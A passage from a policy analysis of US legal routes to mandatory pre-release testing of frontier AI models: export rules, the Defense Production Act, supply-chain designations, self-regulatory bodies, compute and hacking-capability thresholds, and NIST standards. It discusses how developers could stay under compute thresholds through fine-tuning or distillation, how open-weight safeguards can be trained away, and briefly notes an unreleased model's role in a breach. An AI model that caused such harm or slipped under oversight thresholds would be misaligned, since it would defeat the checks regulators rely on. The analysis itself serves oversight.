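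The law also may not cover chatbots. A foreign customer who types a question into Fable 5 never receives the model, which stays on a server. In 2009 Commerce advised that its export regulations did not cover the service of supplying computing capacity over the internet. Officials could reply that a model's answers can contain controlled technology, such as a working exploit. No court ruled on this question in June, because the controls ended through what Thomas calls informal negotiations.

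The 2018 Act also exempts these decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies usually use to challenge an agency for acting without good reasons. A company that sued would have to argue that Commerce had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. But the regulations generally exempt software that its owner has already published, so Commerce would have to act before a company put an open-weight model online.

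### Supply-chain designations and the Anthropic case

Federal purchasing law also lets the government exclude a supplier whose products could expose government systems to sabotage or spying. The Pentagon can refuse to buy from that supplier and can stop its own contractors from using the products in the military work that a designation covers. Commentators mostly associated these powers with foreign suppliers until the Pentagon used them against Anthropic in February 2026.

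Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, so the company challenged the designations in two courts, and the results conflict. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September an appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

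The appeals court's reasoning could apply to many developers besides Anthropic. Every developer of a closed model can change how the model behaves after a customer has started using it. If that ability is enough to make a supplier a risk, the Pentagon could make the same case against almost any of them, including one that refused a test. The California ruling offers some protection, but mainly to a company that has argued with the government in public. A developer that declined the NSA's request without giving a reason would find it harder to show that officials were punishing it for its opinions.

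Even a lawful designation would not lead to a test of the model. The company would lose military customers and perhaps some contractors, who may not want to use one model for Pentagon projects and another for other work. It could still release the model to everyone else.

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to supply the Korean War. Presidents have since used it for vaccines, missiles, minerals and energy. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes three parts that remain. Title I lets the president require companies to accept government contracts and fill them ahead of other work. Title III provides for loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production. Title VII includes powers to gather information and to sponsor agreements among competitors.

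In February the Pentagon threatened to use the Act to get Claude on its own terms, but it chose the supply-chain laws instead. Title I looks like the most promising part of the Act for a government that wants a model, but Congress designed it for shortages. The president has to find that the item is "a scarce and critical material essential to the national defense", and that the government cannot otherwise get it without seriously disrupting the civilian market. A developer can copy a model as often as it likes, so it would be hard to call one scarce. Commerce's regulations also let a company turn down a priority order for something it does not supply, and a developer could say that it does not yet supply an unreleased model to anyone.

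Title III of the Defense Production Act offers companies money but does not require them to take it. In October 2026 the administration was using the Act to help fund a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). The administration could perhaps subsidise secure testing centres in the same way, but a company that didn't want its models tested could decline to use them.

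#### The 2023 reporting demand

The Biden administration used the information power in Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023. The order directed Commerce to require regular reports from companies that were training, or planned to train, models using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the model's parameters from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them.

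This was the closest the federal government had come to a compulsory rule for frontier models, but it only required companies to report. Companies did not have to let officials run their own tests, and officials could not use the rule to stop a release. In September 2024 Commerce proposed a regulation that would have required quarterly reports, but it had not finished the regulation when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

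Lawyers disagreed about whether the Act supported the demand. Critics argued that Congress meant this power for surveys of the defence industry, such as asking factories how many engines they could build, not for continuous supervision of a civilian product. Supporters pointed to the Act's broad wording, which lets the president collect whatever information is "necessary or appropriate" to administer it. The order ended before any court ruled on the question.

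A new president could quickly issue the same demand, and the company in the example would then have to disclose what its own tests had found. Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. The fine is trivial for an AI developer, but the prison term is a serious threat to its executives. The same section allows officials to inspect a company's "premises or property". A government lawyer might argue that a model is property and that running tests on it is an inspection. This is probably the best argument that existing law allows compulsory testing, but it is untried, and a judge might doubt that Congress gave the government so much power over AI in a 1950 clause about record-keeping.

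#### Protection for voluntary agreements

Antitrust law makes it risky for competitors to agree on safety rules. If five developers agreed to hold back any model that failed the same hacking test, a customer or a smaller rival could accuse them of conspiring to delay products. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can sponsor a "voluntary agreement" among companies in response to a threat to national defence, and a company that follows the agreement can use it as a defence in an antitrust suit.

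Companies get this protection only under government supervision. The attorney general, after consulting the chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has to find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose. A government official must run the meetings. The defence covers only actions within the scope of the agreement, and the company has to prove that its actions qualify. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this kind of agreement in 2020 so that suppliers of masks, ventilators and drugs could coordinate during the pandemic.

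Thomas proposes using such an agreement to start an early version of the AI standards body without waiting for Congress. Developers would write testing guidelines together and submit them to CAISI for approval. This seems the most practical way to begin under existing law, and it fits the plan for shared standards in the September accord, which does not itself give the six signatories antitrust protection. But no company has to join a voluntary agreement, so it would help willing developers cooperate but would not force the developer that refused a test to take one.

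#### Whether the Act is in force

The Act was in force on 5 December 2026, but most of it was due to expire on 11 December. Congress has always given it an end date. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026) reports that Trump signed a stopgap spending law on 2 September. The Senate's text of the law, on the government's publications site GovInfo, moved the Act's expiry from 30 September to 11 December.

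The Defense Production Act could lapse again. It has lapsed twice in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and from October to November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. During the 2025 lapse, agencies could not issue new priority contracts, although they could arguably still place orders under some older ones, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. A new reporting demand like Biden's would face the same problem, because the power to obtain information expires along with most of the Act.

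The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists the Act's section on voluntary agreements as one of four provisions with no expiry date. Thomas's plan therefore does not depend on whether Congress renews the Act in December.

Congress may also make the Act harder to use. In April, a House committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would extend the Act to 30 September 2031. The bill would let a president use Title I, for example to force a contract on an AI developer, only after declaring a national emergency or natural disaster, or after the health secretary had declared a public health emergency. The bill had no Senate companion by mid-August, according to the Congressional Research Service.

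### The limits on creating a new body

All of these powers belong to existing agencies. The draft order described in August would set up a new organisation with authority over an industry, which is harder to do.

The Government Corporation Control Act of 1945 bars agencies from creating corporations to act for them unless a law specifically allows it. In the 1990s the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) arranged for an industry association to set up two non-profit corporations to distribute subsidies for internet connections in schools and rural clinics. In 1998 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, applied the act and concluded that the FCC had no authority to do this. The FCC then moved the work to another non-profit, the Universal Service Administrative Company.

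AI developers could get around the rule by founding the body themselves, as brokers and stock exchanges have done. Officials could then attend its meetings, share information with it and favor its standards in government purchasing, but they could not give it legal power over a company that had not joined. The more control the White House took, for example by choosing the directors, the more the body would look like a government corporation that Congress had not approved.

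Money is another limit. The Constitution forbids spending from the Treasury without an appropriation by Congress, and an agency that collects fees must normally pay them into the Treasury unless a law lets it keep them. The September stopgap holds most programmes at 2026 levels and, according to GovCon Wire, stops agencies from starting projects that had no funding that year. Companies could fund a private body through membership dues, but the agency supervising it would need its own experts to judge the body's work and would have to pay them from a budget that Congress approved for something else.

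#### The SEC's authority

Bessent's plan would have the SEC supervise the new body. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 gives the SEC power over stock exchanges, clearing houses and associations of securities brokers and dealers, such as FINRA. An executive order cannot turn OpenAI or Google into a securities broker or dealer, so an association of AI developers could not register under this law.

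The SEC has one power that would apply to some developers, which is to require companies that sell shares to the public to disclose serious risks to investors. A listed developer might have to reveal that its model could write exploits if that ability exposed the company to large lawsuits. But the rule protects shareholders from undisclosed risks, and a company that fully disclosed a danger could still release the model immediately.

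As Thomas points out, Congress has put self-regulatory bodies under the supervision of agencies other than the SEC for futures trading, the reliability of the electric grid and horse racing. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, was therefore too narrow in calling the SEC the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate power to such bodies and oversee them. These other laws do not help the White House much, since each covers one industry and none mentions AI.

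### When a private body may make rules

If Congress did pass a law for an AI body, the body would be subject to the private nondelegation doctrine, the constitutional rule that a private organisation may not make binding rules without government approval and control. The doctrine began with Carter v. Carter Coal Co. (1936), which concerned a 1935 law that let the larger coal producers, together with miners' representatives, agree wages and hours that would bind every other producer in their district. The Supreme Court struck this down because some companies were regulating the business of their competitors.

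Congress tried again with a law under which coal producers only proposed minimum prices and a federal commission decided them. The Court upheld it in 1940, in Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins. This arrangement, in which industry drafts proposals and an agency decides, has been the model for legal self-regulation ever since.

The dispute over Amtrak, the passenger railway, showed that conflicts of interest can also create legal problems. Congress had told Amtrak and a federal agency to jointly write performance standards that affected the freight railways, which own most of the track. An appeals court first treated Amtrak as private and found the arrangement unconstitutional. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that Amtrak was part of the government for this purpose. The appeals court struck the arrangement down again in 2016, this time because Amtrak was helping to regulate railways it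 competed with for track. An AI standards body would face the same complaint if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google controlled its board and a smaller developer had to obey its rules.

The most useful case on how much control an agency needs over a private rule-making body comes from horse racing. In 2020 Congress authorized a private authority to write national rules on doping and track safety. The FTC could reject the authority's rules only if they were inconsistent with the law, not because it considered them bad policy. In National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black (2022), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court in New Orleans, held that this gave the FTC too little control. Congress responded within weeks by letting the FTC change the authority's rules. The same court accepted the rulemaking system in 2024 but objected to the authority's power to investigate and punish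 people without enough FTC control. Two other appeals courts upheld the amended law.

The clearest decision on enforcement involves FINRA, which tried to expel Alpine Securities, a brokerage, through a fast procedure that would have put the firm out of business before the SEC could review the case. In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington blocked the expulsion until the SEC could review it. The court did not find FINRA as a whole unconstitutional, and lesser penalties were not at issue. A private body that could immediately ban an AI model from the market might do the same kind of irreversible damage, because a developer can lose its lead after a few weeks' delay.

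In June 2025 the Supreme Court was more permissive in FCC v. Consumers' Research. The case concerned the Universal Service Administrative Company, the non-profit to which the FCC had moved its subsidy work. Opponents said a private company was in effect setting a charge on telephone bills. The Court upheld the system by six votes to three, because the company only made calculations and recommendations and the FCC remained in charge. The Court then told the lower courts to reconsider the horse racing cases in light of this decision.

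These rulings allow for an AI self-regulatory body supervised by an agency. The agency would need to approve the body's rules before they took effect and, to be safe, have the power to rewrite them. It would also need to review serious penalties before they did lasting harm. Thomas adds that the agency should be able to enforce the rules itself, since leaving enforcement entirely to the private body would risk another legal challenge.

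But in each of these cases a law authorized the scheme, and the judges were deciding how much power Congress could pass on. With an executive order alone, Congress would not have passed on any power. If the body told the company in the example to submit its model and the company ignored it, neither the body nor its supervisor could point to a legal duty that the company had broken.

### Trump v. Slaughter and the independent agencies

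For ninety years, Congress could also try to shield a regulator from politics by making it an independent agency. The president appointed its leaders but could dismiss them only for reasons such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court approved this arrangement in 1935 in Humphrey's Executor v. United States, a case about the FTC. In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner, without giving any of the reasons the law requires, and she sued.

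Trump's victory in Trump v. Slaughter means, according to Thomas, that a president can remove the leaders of independent agencies at will. A president could therefore dismiss an SEC commissioner for insisting on blocking a favoured company's model, or for refusing to block a rival's. The choice between the SEC, the Commerce Department and a new agency now depends mostly on their expertise, because none of them is guaranteed independence from the president.

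Thomas uses this to argue for self-regulation. The president cannot dismiss the directors of a private non-profit, so the body could keep some independence that a government agency has lost. Thomas would give directors staggered terms of more than four years and let only the board remove them.

The nondelegation cases, however, allow a private body to make rules only if a government agency controls the result, and after Slaughter that agency answers to the president. An independent board could still draft the rules, hire the testers and publish its reasons, but if the White House disliked a rule, it could have the agency reject or rewrite it. Thomas would restrict this by law, with limits on the subjects the agency could change, a requirement to give reasons and a right to go to court. Those safeguards would make interference slower and more visible, but a determined president could still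 interfere a great deal.

### What a statute would add

Congress could make it illegal to release a dangerous model without a test, which no existing legal power does. It could also fund the testers, protect cooperating companies from antitrust suits and give developers a way to appeal. A statute would last longer than an executive order because repealing it would take a vote of both houses, whereas Trump ended Biden's reporting requirement with his signature alone.

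Some plans that start with voluntary testing still need a law later, because only Congress can make testing mandatory. Hassabis proposed that companies first volunteer their models for testing at least 30 days before release, and that testing become mandatory for distribution in the United States once it had proved effective. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told Kahn that a voluntary start was understandable but that "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system was necessary. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called on Congress to make testing mandatory on the day Trump signed the June order.

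Members of Congress disagree about what to make mandatory. The Congressional Research Service lists two proposals. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require evaluations before release, but it addresses discrimination in decisions such as hiring and housing, so a model that writes exploits could pass. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, a discussion draft in July, covers transparency and security testing for frontier models, so it is more relevant to that risk. The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Trahan co-sponsors, also covers the most capable models.

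#### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would create a testing programme in the Energy Department for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over a model's code, training data and parameters. A company that released a model without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. Hawley welcomed Trump's June order but told Roll Call that he would go farther.

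Under this bill, the company in the example could not lawfully release a model above the computing-power threshold until the company had cooperated with the testers. The bill would not apply to a model below that threshold, however good the model was at hacking.

At first, the bill also requires only cooperation. A developer could take part in the programme, get an alarming result and still release the model, because the bill sets no passing mark. It asks the Energy Department to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress within about a year, which could include a licence. This sequence makes some sense, because officials would learn what the tests can measure before a company's business depended on them. But a developer could release a dangerous model before the permanent system was in place.

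The choice of department is debatable. The Energy Department runs the national laboratories, which have large computers and long experience with nuclear secrets. Thomas objects that the department has no culture of regulating and would see every question in terms of energy. Thomas would rather build the supervisor around CAISI, separated from NIST but still in the Commerce Department.

#### The Anthropic draft

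On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) describes a more cautious design. Evaluators would not need a licence. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws, but Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

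Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic would be one of the companies under the law, so its preferences deserve some suspicion. Its experience in June explains the emphasis on courts. Under the reported draft, officials who wanted to take Fable 5 off the market would have had to show a judge their evidence. Open licensing for evaluators also has a practical argument, because few people can test these models and a licence would make the shortage worse. But it could also let a developer look for a lenient evaluator.

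The court standard would be hard to meet against a company that refuses a test. A model that writes exploits might do enormous damage over a year of use by thousands of criminals without any single attack that a judge would call imminent and catastrophic. The best evidence of the danger would come from testing the model, so unless the final bill also required the company to allow the test, the government would have to prove its case without having examined the model.

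## Deciding which models are covered

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill determines which models are covered by the computing power used to train them. Executive Order 14409 uses a model's hacking ability, and Anthropic has proposed a test of the developer's finances. If a small company trained a modest-sized model that wrote excellent exploits, only the test of hacking ability would cover it.

### Training compute

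Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while training a model. For a language model, a common rule of thumb is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how the parameters should change.

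Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which matches the figure in *Models over 1e25 FLOP*, a list by the research institute Epoch AI. That is above the 10²⁵ operations at which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk, but well below the 10²⁶ in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. Meta would have reached 10²⁶ by training the same model on about 41 trillion tokens. A model with a trillion parameters would reach it with about 17 trillion tokens.

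Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count. Meta designed Llama 4 Behemoth with nearly two trillion parameters, of which it uses 288 billion for each token. With 30 trillion training tokens, the rule gives 5.2 × 10²⁵ operations. Using the full two trillion parameters by mistake would give 3.6 × 10²⁶ and wrongly place the model above the American threshold.

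Developers can also estimate the number of operations by multiplying the number of chips, the hours they ran and their working speed. The European Commission's guidelines accept either method if the estimate is accurate to within 30%, according to Mayer Brown (2025). PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports a Commission example in which 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s came to 6.5 × 10²³ operations.

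Outsiders find it harder to estimate a model's training compute because many developers no longer publish the details needed to calculate it. Without them, Epoch AI estimates compute from the model's benchmark scores, and its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A model that took 9 × 10²⁵ operations might appear to have taken anywhere from 4 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶. A regulator enforcing a compute threshold would therefore need the developer's own records.

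The choice of compute threshold greatly affects how many companies a rule covers. In a list that stops in mid-2025, Epoch AI identified 33 models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Only two of them, Claude Opus 4 and Grok-3, had a numerical estimate above 10²⁶, and Epoch called its estimate for Claude Opus 4 speculative.

Compute's big practical advantage over the alternatives is that developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts, so they can hire lawyers, book testers and plan a release date months ahead.

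### What a compute count misses

A compute threshold is based on the assumption that models below it are not dangerous. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes several ways a developer can get the abilities of a very large model while staying under the threshold.

A company can start from somebody else's model and train it further. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that the EU treats the company that modifies a model as its provider if the extra training used more than a third of the original compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. A company could train the model intensively on exploit-writing with a tiny fraction of that.

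Another is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. The Commission's guidelines also count the larger model's compute, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). This works when a company distils its own model, but is much harder to apply when a company has secretly distilled a competitor's, as US officials accuse Chinese developers of doing.

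A model can also improve without further training if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts at a problem. Ansari suggests that an ability that would take 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers immediately might take only 10²⁴ in one that reasons at length. These figures are illustrative, but a hundredfold gap would take a model from the American threshold to well below the European one. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes also counting the computing power used at run time. But customers decide how much of it to buy, so nobody can know the total on the day of release.

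Developers could also evade a compute limit. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that such a limit works only if dangerous models need large clusters of chips that somebody monitors. If developers learn to spread training across many small sites, the government would have to watch much smaller clusters or look for suspicious traffic between them. The United States is poorly prepared for this, since Trump revoked the order that made owners of very large clusters report them.

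Ansari still considers compute useful for a first screening, which seems right. A compute threshold could require developers to tell the government about large training runs, and later tests could show whether a model needs anything more.

### The size of the firm

Revenue is easier to check than compute, because companies already have auditors. A revenue test also spares universities and small businesses from rules they could not afford to follow. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses both tests, reserving its fullest duties for developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

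Revenue is a poor measure of danger. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product. A revenue test would not have covered it, whatever it was training. Spending is a better guide, and in 2025 Anthropic suggested that rules might apply to companies with about $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual research or capital spending. Thomas describes Anthropic's 2026 proposal as a combination of financial triggers.

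Even spending becomes a weaker signal of a model's capabilities as training gets cheaper. A firm-size test is much more useful for deciding how much paperwork a company can handle than for judging whether its model can break into a hospital's computer systems.

### Measured hacking ability

A capability threshold covers a model because of what it can do. For hacking, testers mainly use two kinds of exercise.

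The first is a set of separate problems. CyberGym, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, contains 1,507 past flaws from 188 software projects. For each flaw, the model receives a description of it and the old code, and has to write an input that crashes the old version but not the repaired one. This is easy to score automatically, but a crash is only the beginning of most attacks, and a real attacker usually has no description to start from.

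The second is a cyber range, a simulated computer network on which testers measure whether a model can carry out an attack. The model might have to break in, steal a password, move to a more important machine and copy a protected file. Testers record how far it gets and how often it finishes. The UK AI Security Institute uses such ranges. They are closer to real hacking than separate problems are, but if no one is defending the range, an attack can look easier than it would be against a well-run company.

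The score depends heavily on how the testers run the exercise. A model that can run its own code and use a debugger will do better than one that has to write an exploit without testing it. The number of attempts matters even more. If a model succeeds 5% of the time and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 40% for ten attempts and 92% for fifty. At $20 an attempt, fifty would cost $1,000, a small sum for a criminal gang that expects a large ransom. In practice the gain from repeated attempts is often smaller, because a model may make the same mistake every time and defenders may notice the failures.

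So "can write working exploits" is not yet a usable threshold. A rule would have to specify the targets, the tools, the number of attempts, the budget and whether testers switch off the model's safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model, but a test with safeguards on might have brought only Mythos under the rule. Testers would also need to repeat the test after release, since better tools could enable an unchanged model to meet the threshold.

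Benchmarks also become less useful over time, because once every new model scores close to 100%, a test can no longer distinguish dangerous models from the rest. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, gives this as a reason to keep using compute for now to decide which models are covered, and to add capability tests as an option.

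### The cost of a secret threshold

Developers can ask officials whether a model under development is above the NSA director's classified threshold. This helps a company that already has a model to show, but it is less useful to one still deciding what to train or when to promise a model to customers. Axios reported in August that companies wanted clarity early for this reason.

Axios reported that the White House did not let anyone photograph the framework at the August briefing, so companies have been relying on memory. One source summed up the framework's definition as the government telling developers that they know when they are making a new frontier model, "you know what I mean". In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the models the framework covers among the unknowns.

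Accounts of the definition also differ. Axios' sources said it referred to national security risks in general. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) cites people familiar with the matter who said it concerned state-of-the-art performance on hacking benchmarks. A model with alarming biological knowledge and ordinary hacking skills would be covered under the first account but not the second.

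"State-of-the-art" is a strange standard for danger because it compares models with each other. Ramkumar's sources expected the framework to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta and SpaceX might not have to take part. If Meta released a model next year that matched this year's best, it could fall outside the definition even though it could do the same damage. A fixed threshold for ability would avoid this, though officials might want to raise it once defenders had repaired the flaws such models find.

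A developer that cannot predict whether its model is covered must either risk holding back a harmless model for up to 30 days or release it and risk officials objecting later. Executives told Ramkumar that skipping the review would be risky, so the secrecy probably leads cautious companies to submit more models than the NSA needs. Smaller companies that were not at the briefing cannot even make an informed guess.

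The NSA could lessen this problem by publishing the type of attack, the budget, the passing level and a few practice problems, while keeping the real problems secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) focuses more on the risk of having one official both set the standard and judge models against it. It recommends that federally funded research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory act as outside assessors. These centres do not depend on AI developers for money and already have secure facilities. But they work for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be better at catching technical errors than at resisting pressure from the government.

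### Open-weight models

The August framework exempts open-weight models. But officials told companies at the briefing that they were considering adding them, according to the Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026).

Testers of an open model have to assume that its safeguards will be removed, because anyone who downloads the model can train them away. Its developer therefore can't rely on the argument, available to developers of closed models, that filters make a powerful model safe to sell.

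Thomas proposes a government registry for open models that are already available. Officials would test each model at public expense, and businesses could use only the models that passed. If a model failed, a company could propose a fix and pay for another test. Businesses would also have to declare, under threat of a penalty, that they had not weakened the safeguards or made the model more dangerous.

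A registry would work reasonably well for a bank or a hospital, which has lawyers and a reputation to protect, so it can keep unsafe models out of ordinary commerce. It would do almost nothing about a criminal who runs a model on a private computer, because it cannot recall a model that has already been released.

### Foreign models

American officials cannot easily inspect a Chinese company's training records, so a compute threshold is hard to apply to its models. A capability test is easier to apply if the model is open, since officials can download and test it without the developer's help.

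Thomas would regulate foreign models through the American companies that supply them. Cloud providers and resellers could not offer a closed foreign model until the standards body had certified the version sold in the United States. Foreign developers would have to follow the body's rules but could not vote on them, partly because their staff could not get clearance for secret tests. Thomas accepts that a determined individual could still get around the restrictions, but argues that businesses account for most of the use and much of the risk.

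The Trump administration has considered several narrower measures. Axios reports that one was an order in 2025 under which American companies could host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. The Commerce Department also weighed putting developers on its Entity List, which restricts trade with named foreign companies. An advantage of the liability plan is that the government would not need to test every model. But a company can sensibly accept liability only if it can judge the risk, and few hosting companies could do that for a frontier model.

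In the long run, Google wants countries to test their own companies' models and recognise each other's approvals. This might be possible between the United States and Britain, but it is hard to imagine the United States and China accepting each other's certificates for a model's hacking ability.

### Models used only inside the developer

The June order ties its 30-day review to a planned release, so it does not cover a model that a company uses only internally, even if thousands of employees and agents use it every day. An unreleased model was involved in the Hugging Face breach, which showed that such models can harm outsiders. According to Axios, the framework also has no process for companies to report such incidents publicly.

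Thomas would make internal models pass safety tests too and let the standards body's staff audit the whole process, starting with the choice of training data. EU law already applies to internal use with narrow exceptions, according to research Ansari cites, but regulators have not worked out what this means in practice.

One difficulty is deciding when internal use begins. Researchers constantly try out unfinished models, and fully testing each version would slow them down for little benefit. A sensible starting point would be when a model can first run code with access to the internet or the company's main systems. A compute threshold is more useful here than elsewhere, because a company whose training run passes 10²⁶ operations could be required to notify officials before training ends, leaving time to arrange a test.

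### Who should be able to move the threshold

Any fixed threshold will become outdated, so someone needs the power to change it. Congress would probably be too slow. An industry body would be faster, but the threshold would affect its members' own businesses. They could set it high enough to exempt their own models, or low enough to burden smaller competitors with costs that OpenAI or Google would hardly notice. If the threshold also decides who may vote, members could keep newcomers off the board while competing with them in the same market.

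The draft order on a self-regulatory organisation could have this problem because the organisation's members would be the makers of what The Information calls "state-of-the-art models". If they could define that phrase, they would be choosing their own membership.

Thomas would therefore give the decision to the supervising agency, with the industry body only advising. The agency would later replace the 10²⁶ threshold with a capability test. It could also designate individual companies that had clearly organized themselves to avoid the rules. Start-ups building new models would be members from the beginning so they could defend their interests.

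The agency needs the power to designate individual models, because companies have a reason to stop just below any published threshold. This is also the easiest power to abuse, since an agency under the president's control could use it against a company the White House disliked. The EU lets companies present evidence that a model above its compute threshold does not pose systemic risk. An American law could give companies the same right, along with written reasons for each designation and an appeal to a court.

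## Writing a cybersecurity standard for AI models

No finished American document explains what a developer should do once a rule covers its frontier model. NIST publishes advice on building AI software securely, and European bodies have adopted two AI standards since December 2025. But an inspector could not use any of these documents to decide whether a developer guards its most dangerous model well enough.

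### Two meanings of AI cybersecurity

An "AI cybersecurity standard" can be about protecting a model from attackers, who might steal its weights (its trained parameters), poison its training data or tamper with its code. It can also be about protecting other people from the model. A developer can succeed at one and fail at the other, since it could guard its weights well but sell access to people who want to write ransomware.

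The two aims are connected because someone who steals a closed model's weights can remove its safeguards, as anyone can with an open-weight model. Protecting weights therefore matters most for the models that could do the most damage.

NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile, a guide to managing these risks, covers securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence and thwarting AI-enabled attacks. The guidance on thwarting attacks is for potential victims, such as a hospital preparing for hackers who use AI. It does not cover how developers should make their models less useful to those hackers. NIST's closest document on that subject is AI 800-1, a draft guide to managing the misuse of powerful models.

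Executive Order 14409 deals mainly with the harm a model can do to others, which the government measures with a secret test. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy saw the order as a shift from public-facing standards to national security evaluation. As a result, the public documents are mostly about protecting the model, while the government's main work on protecting people from the model is classified.

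### The 2013 order and the NIST Cybersecurity Framework

NIST has written a national cybersecurity document on a president's orders before. In 2012 the Senate failed to pass a bill on the security of critical infrastructure, so President Barack Obama signed Executive Order 13636 on 12 February 2013. The order gave NIST eight months to produce a preliminary version of a voluntary framework for companies such as banks and power suppliers, and a year to finish it.

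NIST asked the public for written comments and held five workshops around the country. More than 3,000 people from industry, universities and government took part. NIST published the Cybersecurity Framework on 12 February 2014, exactly a year after the order.

The framework has three parts. The first, called the core, lists 98 outcomes under five headings: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. One outcome is "Data-at-rest is protected" (data at rest means stored files). Next to this outcome, NIST cites the sections of existing standards that explain how to achieve it. The second part describes how methodically an organisation manages its risks, in four tiers from "partial" to "adaptive". The third is a profile, in which a company compares the outcomes it achieves now with a target it sets for itself.

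The framework has no pass mark, so a company could decide that weak encryption was good enough for its stored files and still be using it correctly. This flexibility and the decision to rely on existing standards help explain how NIST finished so quickly.

The research firm Gartner estimated that 30% of US organisations were using the framework by 2015. In 2017 Trump ordered federal agencies to use it, and Italy based a national framework on it. NIST revised it in 2018 and again in 2024, when it added a sixth heading, govern.

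The evidence that the framework improved security is much weaker. Twelve organisations that used it told the Government Accountability Office in 2020 that they had seen varying degrees of improvement. But the agencies responsible for the 16 critical infrastructure sectors had not collected data on sector-wide improvements. By 2022, agencies had worked out how widely companies used the framework in only three of the sectors. Even with better data, it would be hard to tell whether the framework helped, because companies that already cared about security were probably more likely to adopt it. Each company also sets its own target, so there is no common score to compare.

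NIST could probably write a similar framework for AI developers within a year if a president asked for one, and developers would probably use it. But the government still wouldn't know from the framework whether any of them was secure. Flexible targets made sense in 2013, when NIST was writing for thousands of organisations as different as rural water companies and Wall Street banks. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and they have similar things to protect, so setting one minimum for all of them is more reasonable.

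### The documents a new body could build on

In July 2024, NIST finished SP 800-218A, *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a profile that adds AI-specific practices to an older guide for software makers. NIST wrote it under Biden's 2023 order, which Trump revoked, but NIST still refers to it in its current plans. The profile recommends keeping weights separate from training data. It gives encryption, approval by several people and machines with no network connection as examples of extra protection, and developers decide which of these the risk justifies. It covers a model's development but not its operation after release.

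The Cyber AI Profile is less advanced. NIST released a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January. Farmer and Abutouq write in *Cyber AI Profiles* that an initial public draft is supposed to follow. NIST held three more working sessions in April and May. Its project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments" after the government changed its term for AI in the autumn.

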